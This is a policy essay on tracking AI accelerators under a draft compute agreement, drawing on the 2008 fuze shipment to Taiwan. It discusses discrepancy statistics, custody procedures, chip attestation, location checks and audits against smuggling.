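A suspicious government could have seen the shipment of fuzes to Taiwan as a covert arms transfer. The United States had sent classified missile parts, in containers marked as something else, to an island that China claims as its territory, and did not announce this for nearly twenty months.

China protested on 26 March 2008, the day after the announcement. According to AP's *China protests US mistaken delivery* (2008), the foreign ministry spokesman Qin Gang expressed "strong displeasure" and demanded an investigation and a report on its findings. He also repeated China's demand that the United States stop selling arms to Taiwan. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *China airs concern at US missile fuses shipment to Taiwan* that he asked for "truthful and detailed information" and urged Washington to keep to the joint communiqué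 of 17 August 1982 on those sales. The mistake gave China another argument against the arms sales, whether or not it believed the American explanation.

American officials said that their policy had not changed. The television station 6abc quoted Christopher Hill, the senior American diplomat for East Asia, as saying that officials had briefed the Chinese in both capitals. Arms Control Today reported that Ryan Henry, the senior Pentagon policy official, called the shipment "an error in process only". Henry also said that if the shipment had broken any treaty, the violation was unintentional, but a treaty partner would want evidence of that.

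The matter seems to have caused little trouble in private. President Bush phoned President Hu Jintao on the day of the protest. In the White House's *Press Briefing by National Security Advisor Stephen Hadley* (2008), Hadley said that Bush had told Hu a mistake had been made, that they had barely discussed it, and that China's public account of the call left it out. Hu may have believed the explanation, or thought four old fuzes were not worth a quarrel when they also had Tibet and North Korea to discuss. A similar error under a chip agreement might cause more trouble if relations were worse or other chips were already missing.

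### What the examination of the fuzes could show

Donald's investigators compared the four assemblies returned from Taiwan, and their packaging, with three controls that had never left American custody. The design dated from the 1960s, so any assembly might have had scratches or signs of old repairs. Marks on all seven would probably have come from normal handling, but a mark found only on the returned four would have needed an explanation.

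This comparison could have revealed physical interference, such as tool marks or replaced parts, but not whether someone had photographed or X-rayed an assembly without leaving a trace. The three controls were also a small sample and had not made the same journey, so shipping could have caused some differences.

Censors removed the results from the public report, and senators heard about them in a closed session, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Shipment of Sensitive Missile Components to Taiwan*. At a U.S. Department of Defense briefing in June 2008, Gates said the investigation had "yielded no evidence" that the assemblies were compromised in Taiwan. That is a weaker claim than saying nobody there had studied them. Henry had told reporters in March, weeks before Donald finished his work, that the storage site showed no sign of tampering.

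The forensic work also did little to address China's main concern, which was whether the United States had sent the fuzes on purpose. Marks on the fuzes could only help show whether anyone in Taiwan had opened them. The fifth assembly, which never left for Taiwan, is better public evidence of an honest mistake, because someone running a covert programme would have had no obvious reason to mislabel a part and leave it on a shelf in Utah. Taiwan's complaint about the delivery also suggests a mistake. But China had no inspectors who could check any of this, and all of the evidence came from the two governments it had reason to suspect.

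### Fifty missing chips among a million

Suppose a country registers one million chips, and one record in 10,000 is wrong. This rate is hypothetical because nobody has published a measured one for AI accelerators. Inspectors should expect about 100 discrepancies. Chance variation has a standard deviation of about 10 (the square root of 100), so the number will usually fall between 80 and 120.

If someone diverts 50 chips, the expected total rises to 150, five standard deviations above normal. An honest country would reach 150 by chance only about twice in a million reports. Inspectors who knew the error rate exactly would have good reason to be suspicious.

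But inspectors would not know the error rate exactly. The plausible error rates for the Hill depot alone differed by a factor of more than 20. Even if the true rate for chips were between half and double the assumed rate, an honest country could expect anywhere from 50 to 200 discrepancies, so 150 would be unremarkable.

Because the rate is uncertain, inspectors could miss a diversion or suspect an honest country. If the true rate is half the assumed one, a country that diverts 50 chips will report about 100 discrepancies, as the inspectors expected. If the true rate is double the assumed one, an honest country will report about 200, and inspectors who trust the assumed rate will conclude that 100 chips are missing.

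Inspectors could avoid false accusations by raising the alarm only above 230 discrepancies, about two standard deviations above the highest honest average. But a country with the lowest error rate could then divert about 180 chips without triggering the alarm. If those were H100s in one building, they could reach the draft agreement's training limit in about 65 days.

Checking more chips would not solve this. Among 20 million chips, roughly the world total, inspectors would expect 2,000 errors, with random variation of only about 45. But the error rate itself is uncertain, and the effect of that uncertainty grows in proportion to the number of chips, so the expected number of errors could be anywhere from 1,000 to 4,000.

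Inspectors could first try to measure the rate of honest errors. To know it to within about 10%, they would need to find around 100 errors they were sure were honest, which would mean checking about a million records. By then they would have investigated as many discrepancies as the country had reported.

### Why tracing each chip works better

Inspectors could instead find out what happened to each chip on the list of discrepancies. They might learn that a clerk mistyped a serial number, or that a missing chip is in the next building.

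The table shows how many discrepancies would stay unexplained for the same million chips and the same uncertainty about the error rate. It leaves out random variation and assumes that nobody manages to explain away a diverted chip.

| Share of honest errors that inspectors resolve | Unexplained, no diversion | Unexplained, 50 chips diverted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 to 200 | 100 to 250 |
| Half | 25 to 100 | 75 to 150 |
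| 90% | 5 to 20 | 55 to 70 |
| 99% | 0.5 to 2 | 50.5 to 52 |

The two ranges stop overlapping once inspectors resolve more than two-thirds of the honest errors. At 90%, the ranges are far apart, even though nobody knows the error rate any better. If inspectors resolved far fewer than two-thirds, they would be almost as uncertain as before.

The method also depends on what counts as an explanation. If a cheating government can produce convincing stories for 40 of the 50 missing chips, only ten will remain unexplained, which is well within the range expected from honest mistakes. A claim that a chip was scrapped should not count as an explanation unless someone saw its serial number before it was destroyed. Tracing also needs serial numbers, which the draft agreement does not always require.

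Inspectors can find patterns in serial numbers that totals hide. When two chips are swapped by mistake, one is missing from its listed place and another turns up where it isn't listed, so each discrepancy explains the other. When a chip is diverted, there is usually no extra chip elsewhere to match the missing one. If 50 chips are missing from one site and a clerk at another site has entered 50 chips twice, the total will be correct, but comparing serial numbers will show both problems.

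It also makes sense to look harder at missing chips that all passed through one broker or disappeared in the same week, though honest errors come in clusters too. The receiving mistake at Hill put five fuze assemblies under the wrong stock numbers.

Nuclear inspectors often can't trace items in this way, because plutonium in a reprocessing plant is a liquid or a powder. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, about 80 kilograms is uncertain. That is ten times the 8 kilograms that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Chips are separate items, so inspectors can check which one is missing.

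### When someone falsifies the label on purpose

Recent American prosecutions show why inspectors need to check more than the serial number on a sticker. The cases concern breaches of US export controls, since no agreement to consolidate chips exists. Several of the accused have not been convicted.

In December 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice reported in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* that Alan Hao Hsu and his company had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports in a Texas case. According to court documents, Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, and falsified shipping papers about what the goods were and who would receive them.

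Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. They allege that people working for Gong replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, and that the shipping papers described the chips as generic computer parts. They accuse Yuan of helping to organise inspections of the mislabelled chips for a logistics company and agreeing to tell the inspectors not to mention China. By March 2026 both had pleaded not guilty, The Wire China reported.

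The other case became public in March 2026. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that three men linked to an American server maker arranged about $2.5 billion in server sales to a company in Southeast Asia, which sent large numbers of the servers on to China. The men allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas in place of the real servers and showed some of them to the maker's auditors. Prosecutors say the men later prepared replicas, with serial number labels, for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. These are accusations, and one of the three men was still a fugitive when they were announced. According to Fox News, the maker, Supermicro, said that it was not a defendant and had put the two men who were its employees on leave.

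At about $31,000 per chip, $160 million would buy roughly 5,000 H100s. Scattered clerical errors could not plausibly explain a loss of that size among a million chips, even at double the assumed error rate. If the allegations in the server case are true, though, a count would have shown no loss, because the number of servers would have been right. The serial numbers on the labels might have been right too. An inspector would have had to check that the objects were working servers.

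Some of the alleged fraud resembles what happened at Hill, where boxes of sensitive equipment were also labeled as something ordinary. But at Hill, the correct documents were still inside the containers, and the sending base's records showed that it had shipped fuzes. Honest errors tend to leave records that contradict one another, which someone who is cheating has a reason to prevent.

Some objects are also much harder to explain innocently than others. A server with empty slots might have had its modules removed for repair, but thousands of replicas would have to be built deliberately. Even one replica with a real server's serial number would be strong evidence of intent, although inspectors would still have to find out who was responsible, because the government that hosts the warehouse might be a victim of the fraud.

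American prosecutors use evidence such as bank transfers, private messages and surveillance footage to prove intent. International inspectors would probably have much less access to such evidence, so they would often be able to show that a chip was missing but not why.

### How arms-control bodies handle anomalies

The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Its inspectors routinely find anomalies, and most have innocent causes, so the agency starts by asking questions.

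The International Atomic Energy Agency can ask a government to clarify anything in its reports. A government that believes it may have lost a significant amount of material must send a special report unprompted. If the answers are inadequate, the agency can request a special inspection, which may cover places that routine inspections don't. Its board can eventually report a country to the UN Security Council.

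Many countries have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. It bars the agency from checking everything "mechanistically or systematically" but lets it visit certain places selectively to make sure nothing is undeclared, according to *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, a training page from PNNL, an American national laboratory. When the agency wants access to resolve an inconsistency, it normally gives the government a chance to explain first.

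This process can take years. In 2019 the agency asked Iran about possible undeclared nuclear material and activities. Inspectors visited three of the four locations in question in 2019 and 2020 (IAEA, 2025), but the agency was still reporting on the matter five years later. In June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, largely for failing to cooperate fully with these inquiries. Later that year, after attacks on Iranian nuclear sites interrupted inspections, the agency's head asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium, according to another IAEA (2025) document.

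Deadlines can prevent this kind of delay. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government has ten days to answer another member's request for clarification. The draft chip agreement would allow five. But the Taiwan case shows that an honest government may need longer. American officials announced the shipment five days after they realised what Taiwan had. Donald's initial assessment took another 20 days, and his final report came 58 days after his appointment. Five days would have been enough to admit the problem and secure the fuzes, but far too few to explain how they got to Taiwan.

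The strongest inspection tools are also the hardest to use. North Korea refused when the IAEA demanded a special inspection there in 1993. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever asked for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any suspicious site. One reason is that asking for one amounts to a public accusation. If inspectors regularly opened a few servers at random, they could check a suspicious site without accusing anyone.

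### Strict limits or tolerance for error?

Governments would have to decide how many unexplained chips to accept before declaring a violation. Nuclear safeguards offer no settled answer, since governments have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance.

A strict limit is clear, and it gives a powerful country less room to argue its way out of a violation. Tolerating discrepancies can also allow cheating. If inspectors ignored up to 20 unexplained chips in each 90-day report, a careful government could take about 80 a year, five times the number the draft allows in an unmonitored cluster.

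But strict limits produce false alarms. Suppose 20 honest countries each report four times a year and expect 100 discrepancies per report. If anything above 120 counts as a violation, about 2.3% of the reports will exceed the limit by chance. Inspectors would then make about two false accusations a year, even if they knew the error rate exactly.

Strictness can also make the records less accurate. People who expect punishment for any discrepancy have a reason to hide it, much as the missile officers at Malmstrom had a reason to cheat on their tests. A country that looks hard for its own errors will also report more of them than one that doesn't, so a limit on reported errors would punish the more honest country.

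The stronger argument is for tolerating errors but strictly requiring governments to explain them. A large number of discrepancies would trigger an investigation rather than an automatic finding of breach, and a government could report many mistakes without penalty if it showed inspectors where the chips were. It would be in breach if it refused access, missed deadlines without good reason or repeatedly failed to account for chips. Some honest governments would still fail this test, because some chips will be permanently lost and some old records can't be corrected.

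Under such a rule, the United States would have done badly in 2007, when it let Taiwan's written complaint sit for months, but well in March 2008, when it recovered the fuzes and told China within days.

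## Which procedures would catch these errors in chip shipments?

The most useful procedure would be for the receiver to open each delivery and read the serial numbers off the modules before seeing the list of expected ones. The Barksdale crew found the warheads by looking inside a missile, while the staff at Hill shelved four containers without opening them. The other controls below either keep the receiver's reading independent or make sure someone acts on the result. The controls are a proposal based on the failures of 2006 and 2007 and on recent work on chip exports, and nobody has tried them as a set.

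### One shipment, from release to acceptance

Suppose the university lab has to send its rack to a monitored facility. The register lists 32 modules, but a technician has removed three for repair.

#### Before anyone closes the boxes

The lab and the inspectorate first agree on one manifest that lists each module's serial number, sender and destination. Software locks the manifest once both have approved it. Any change cancels the approval, and nothing moves until both approve the new version. Work orders and labels print directly from the manifest, so nobody has to copy numbers onto slides or a whiteboard. At Minot, the pylon swap would have cancelled the old list. At the lab, the repair would reopen the manifest, provided the technician recorded it there.

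One named person at each site should release the shipment. The Defense Science Board likewise wanted the commander of a bomber wing to approve every movement of a nuclear-capable missile outside the storage area.

The lock will fail if it is too inconvenient, for example if each change restarts the 14-day notice period. Scher and colleagues allow emergency transfers for safety or security reasons, with notice as soon as practicable, but a broken module would hardly qualify, so the annexes would need a quick way to approve like-for-like replacements. The lock also preserves any mistakes in the approved manifest.

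Storing full servers, empty servers and defective modules in separate locked areas prevents a different error, in which a mover picks up a full server by reaching for the wrong shelf. But the storage area also serves as a label, so if a full server gets into the area for empty ones, people have a reason to believe it is empty.

Next, someone who did not pack the shipment and has not seen the manifest scans the serial number on each module. Software then compares the scans with the manifest. The person scanning works without the manifest because people who have a list tend to look for agreement with it instead of reading what is there. At the lab, this scan would produce 29 serial numbers instead of 32.

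The blind reading is easy to spoil. A clerk may scan the rack tag or the box instead of the modules because the modules are hard to reach, or a colleague may read the numbers aloud from the packing list. Software can also spoil it by showing a red light at each mismatch and letting the clerk keep trying until the light turns green. The record should keep the first reading, including its mistakes.

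#### Seals and signatures

The person who did the reading then closes the box, fits a numbered seal and adds its number to the manifest. If the seal is intact on arrival, the contents are probably the same as when the box was closed.

An intact seal does not show that the label is right. If 10 of 1,000 boxes have the wrong label when staff seal them, those 10 will arrive with the wrong label even if every seal holds. The seals may even make the error harder to catch, because an unbroken seal gives the receiver a reason not to open the box. With perfect seals, the four containers at Hill would still have reached Taiwan with missile fuzes inside. Staff therefore need to check the label against the contents before sealing a box, and a receiver needs permission to break the seal and a spare one to replace it.

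Seals can also fail physically. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that methods from nuclear monitoring, such as tamper-evident seals and constant video, would be fairly simple to adapt to accelerators. It notes that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, and recommends several layers of protection. This weakness is serious when the threat is smuggling, but it matters little for catching honest mistakes, because someone who misroutes a shipment by accident isn't trying to defeat its seals.

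At each handover, the giver and the receiver both sign for the seal numbers. This catches a missing box, a delivery to an old address and any period when nobody is responsible. Each person should sign with their own credential, because a typed name proves very little, as the emailed forms at Malmstrom showed. The form should also state what the signer checked. A courier can confirm receiving four sealed boxes but not that they contain accelerators, so nobody later in the chain should rely on the courier's signature to identify the contents.

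#### On arrival

The monitored facility checks the seals, opens the boxes and makes its own blind reading, and it receives the manifest only after submitting the result. This second reading catches errors the sender made or missed. It is more independent than a second check at the lab because the facility's staff do not work for the lab.

Receivers will sometimes find a box they cannot identify. When a scan failed at Hill, someone chose a battery's stock number. A receiving system should instead let a clerk enter "unidentified", which would send the box to a locked area and alert the sender. Without that option, a busy clerk has to guess or leave the box on the floor. Even with that option, a manager who dislikes a long list of unidentified boxes may encourage guessing.

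The receiving facility should confirm receipt by identifying the modules before a set deadline. If it does not, software opens a search and notifies the sender, the carrier, the receiver and someone outside all three. Such an alert would have prompted F. E. Warren to look for its four assemblies in 2005. A carrier's delivery scan should not count as meeting the deadline, because a box can arrive on time and then sit unopened for months.

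The deadline must allow for real delivery times. If a site expects 1,000 deliveries a week and 5% arrive late, staff will get 50 searches a week for boxes that are stuck in traffic or customs, and they will soon learn to close the searches without looking for the boxes.

A final rule would bar anyone from destroying a module while a discrepancy that could involve it is open. In 2007 this rule would have prevented the Defense Logistics Agency from authorising disposal of the fuzes before identifying them. The draft agreement also bans salvaging or reselling parts without permission. A nationwide halt on destruction could last indefinitely, though, because a country with a million chips might always have about 100 open discrepancies. It would make more sense to halt destruction only for modules of the same type as those in the shipment, at sites along its route. Even then, broken modules will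 pile up, and staff may close a discrepancy just to free storage space.

### What electronics can add

#### Asking the chip who it is

Recent accelerators can prove their identity through attestation. Each chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign a fresh random message, and a verifier checks the signature against the maker's records. This is already a commercial service, and Intel (2026) documents it for Nvidia's H100 and B200.

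Attestation, in which a chip signs a message to prove its identity, is much more reliable than a sticker. In the alleged server smuggling case, U.S. Department of Justice prosecutors say that men used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto non-working replicas. Such a replica can't sign a message, even if its label is genuine. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests using serial numbers as a first screen and attestation of a powered-on chip as confirmation.

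Current technology is probably good enough to catch honest errors once a server is running. Nvidia has been building software for this kind of inventory, starting with its Blackwell chips, but The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that customers install it themselves. That suits an owner who wants accurate records but is less reassuring when the owner is under suspicion.

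Security against a determined government is much weaker. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in Intel and AMD technologies that protect computations and keys. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls basic serial numbers "not adversarially robust" and estimates that a secure chip identity would take one to three years to develop. Chips that destroy themselves when someone tampers with them might take up to five.

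Attestation also depends on an accurate register. If the factory links a chip's key to the wrong printed serial number, the chip will pass attestation but the register will list the wrong module. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering every powerful chip when it is made, which is the best time to avoid this error. The roughly 20 million chips already in data centres would need registering later, when mistakes are more likely.

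A chip can also be identified by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a stored key that an attacker with the chip might extract. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, had parts of each chip race to update a shared counter and used the order in which they succeeded as a fingerprint. They ran the test 480 times on 24 Nvidia H200s, at about 2.9 seconds a run. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%.

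These are good results for a first attempt, but far from what a register needs. The 95% interval for the second figure goes down to 98.5%, and an error rate of 1.5% would misidentify 15,000 modules in a million. Picking one chip out of a million is also harder than picking one out of 24. Tee and Happel leave open whether a fingerprint stays the same after transport or a power cycle, both of which would happen in every shipment.

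#### Asking the chip where it is

A server at a known place can send a chip a message and time the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. With several servers, an inspector can narrow down the area. This could reveal that a chip is running in the wrong country, but not that it is in the wrong rack or the building next door.

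Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip's software would cost under $1 million and the network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is small for this industry. They also explain that the method works only after someone has installed and connected the chip, which is its main limitation for custody. It can't track a box in a truck or a warehouse, where the Taiwan shipment went wrong.

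The recorded locations of reference points can also be wrong. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) timed signals to internet measurement stations with published coordinates. Of the 169 stations that replied, one did so too quickly to be at its registered location. The analysis could discard that station because the others agreed with one another. An inspector relying on two or three servers might not have noticed the error.

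American politicians have been arguing about whether location checks are ready. The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect whether exported chips have been diverted, and pings are one option. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him they could track chips, though they put nothing in writing. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". A simple version has already worked on H100s and Nvidia is developing its own, so the association's objection looks overstated for basic location checks, but it is stronger if "feasible" means that a state could not defeat them.

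#### Barcodes and radio tags

Scanning a barcode avoids typing errors. Radio tags can be read through cardboard, and a reader at a warehouse door can register a whole pallet in seconds, although metal can block the signal. Barcodes and radio tags both work when a module is switched off, whereas attestation and pings need it to be on.

However, scanning a tag identifies only the tag, so someone still has to match the right tag to the right module. A tag reader would have registered the four containers at Hill as batteries just as quickly as a person did. Tags do help staff find a box and notice when one has left the building. Putting the code on the module, where staff can read it through a clear antistatic bag, would be better than putting it on the box. The window in the cruise missile worked in much the same way.

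### How many boxes to open

If the receiver opens only some of the boxes, the number it must open to have a good chance of finding a wrong one depends mainly on how many are wrong. Suppose 10 boxes in a lot of 1,000 are wrong, and the receiver opens 258 at random. The chance that the first wrong box stays unopened is 742 in 1,000. If it does, the chance that the second also stays unopened is 741 in 999, and so on. Multiplying all ten chances gives just under 5%, so the receiver has just over a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong box.

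| Wrong boxes among 1,000 | Boxes to open for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 50 | 57 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 5 | 450 |
| 2 | 777 |
| 1 | 950 |

Sampling therefore works well for finding common errors but poorly for rare ones. Opening 57 boxes would expose a sender who mislabels one box in 20, but if only one box is wrong, the receiver has to open nearly all of them to find it.

A sample that finds one error can still miss others. If 10 boxes are wrong, a sample of 258 will contain two or three of them on average and leave seven or eight unopened. The receiver should therefore respond to the first error by opening the rest of the lot, rather than correcting only that box. If the sample is clean, the receiver can be 95% confident that fewer than 10 boxes are wrong, but not that every box is right.

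These numbers assume that staff notice the problem whenever they open a wrong box. If they overlook 1 wrong box in 10, the sample must grow from 258 to nearly 290. If only one of the 1,000 boxes is wrong, even opening all of them would give a 90% chance of finding it.

The sample must also be random. Staff in a hurry will open the boxes nearest the door, which probably came off the truck together and may all have been packed by the same careful person. A computer should choose the boxes after the sender has sealed them.

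### When to open everything

Suppose that opening a box, reading the module and resealing it takes ten minutes and costs $10 in labour, a trivial expense for an H100 worth about $31,000. Checking a million modules would cost $10 million and take about 83 years of one person's work. If 1 box in 10,000 is wrong, the receiver spends $100,000 for every error it finds. On these invented costs, the expense per error is less than the value of one H100 only if more than about 1 box in 3,100 is wrong.

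That comparison can overstate the benefit of finding a module, because a mislabelled module is usually not lost and finding it saves less than its price. It can also understate the benefit, because under an agreement an unexplained module can take up weeks of inspectors' time and somewhat reduce trust between governments.

Damage may be a stronger reason than labour to limit how many boxes are opened. If opening a box ruined 1 module in 1,000, opening a million boxes would ruin 1,000 modules and find 100 wrong labels.

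A full check is worth its cost in at least four cases.

- When a facility first takes in a used cluster, because later records will repeat any mistake made then.
- When a small owner packed the boxes by hand.
- When a cluster is close to the 16-chip limit and one module makes a difference.
- Before destruction.

For new modules in factory packaging, it is probably enough to check a sample on arrival and then count every module electronically once staff have installed and switched them on. That count costs very little per module. Broken modules and spares that may never run again are harder to check, but there are far fewer of them. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 modules would replace about nine a week, few enough to open each one.

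### Keeping the checks from wearing away

#### Deliberately planted errors

A procedure can appear to work for years because nothing has tested it. The best remedy is to test it by creating the errors on purpose. An auditor puts a retired module in a box labelled as containing a new one, or removes one module from a server that should have eight, and records what happens.

Planted errors give staff something to find. If 1 box in 10,000 is wrong, a clerk who opens 50 a day will meet an error about once every 200 working days. Planting one error per 500 boxes raises that to about once every ten working days, which should weaken the habit of expecting no errors. Airport X-ray machines similarly insert pictures of weapons into images of passengers' bags.

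Second, they measure how often the check works. If staff catch 45 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is probably between 78% and 97%. If staff also find 18 real errors in the same period, the true number was probably about 20. The contractor at Hill could not have made this estimate because it counted only complaints. A small test proves little, though, because a team that catches all ten planted errors may still miss a quarter of all errors.

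The auditor should also measure whether staff report the errors they find, which staff at Air Force bases often failed to do. A clerk who notices a wrong module and swaps it without telling anyone has passed only the detection half of the test.

Staff may learn to recognise planted errors, especially if the auditor always uses the same kind of box, and they may dismiss a real discrepancy as a test. If the auditor forgets a planted error, a module could really go missing. The auditor therefore needs to vary the errors, leave a sealed list of them with someone outside the site beforehand, and collect every planted item afterwards. Staff should treat each discrepancy as real until the auditor tells them otherwise.

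#### Audits without warning

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill provides only for "periodic" audits, and only as one of several options. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, because an owner who knows the audit date can tidy up or borrow equipment. Short-notice audits also help catch honest neglect, because they show how people work on an ordinary day.

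Surprise audits help only if the auditors inspect the servers in person. In the alleged smuggling case, one compliance auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by the company under audit while a defendant sent pictures of the staged servers, according to CNN (2026). Auditors should visit in pairs that change often and choose for themselves which servers to open.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a cheaper kind of surprise check. An inspector would choose serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those modules to a nearby office, such as an embassy. If 5,000 of a country's million modules were missing, about 600 requests would give a 95% chance of selecting at least one of them. If only 50 were missing, even 1,000 requests would give just a 5% chance. Random returns are therefore a good way to detect large-scale smuggling, but they would probably miss a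 few modules left on shelves. Each return also adds a shipment that could itself go wrong.

#### One owner for the procedure

Someone with the power to change the procedure has to receive these results. In 2008 the Air Force's steering group for nuclear matters had 24 members, worked by consensus and was tracking about 130 actions from the reviews of the Minot flight. Donald found that it had no visible way to judge the overall health of the nuclear force. He recommended a single authority, answerable only to the Air Force's civilian head and top officer.

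The inspectorate could control the common procedure for chip shipments, and one official in each country could be responsible for carrying it out. Anyone who wants to skip or shorten a step would have to ask that official, who would record the reason. The official would also need to know about small fixes. Donald found that quality inspectors were correcting even major problems by training people on the spot, without a documented review of what had caused them.

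A single owner can also weaken the rules officially, as Air Force commands did when they stopped treating missile parts as special. Someone other than the owner should therefore run the planted-error tests and send the results to every member government.

### Objections

The direct cost of these procedures looks modest next to the price of the chips, but delay could cost more. If a $31,000 module lasts four years, each idle day wastes about $21 of its value, twice the assumed cost of opening its box. The 14-day notice need not add much idle time, because the rack can keep running until the movers arrive. Waiting after delivery is worse because the chips sit idle, so a facility should accept a shipment only when it has staff ready to identify it.

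The objection about fatigue is harder to answer. Every new check adds work for tired people, and the Air Force's experience after 2008 shows that constant inspection can wear out the people it is meant to help. Software can take over comparing records, following up and filling in forms, leaving people to open, inspect and seal the shipments. If a check has missed nearly every planted error it was supposed to catch, its owner should redesign or drop it. But dropping a check takes some courage, because whoever does it will be blamed for the next mistake.

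Owners will also object that a register of every module reveals their business plans, and governments may see it as a list of targets. Two techniques could partly address these concerns. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure device that could prove it was in a permitted area without revealing its exact location. Owners could also give inspectors a scrambled version of each serial number and reveal the original only when inspectors select that module. The scrambling would have to include a secret value, because serial numbers follow patterns and a computer could otherwise find them by trying every possibility.

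Secrecy and tracing still conflict once a module goes missing, because an inspector can't find it knowing only that it is somewhere in a permitted area. Owners could reasonably keep most locations private until then, as long as they accept that an unresolved discrepancy gives inspectors the right to see the module's real serial number, its repair tickets and its storage shelf.
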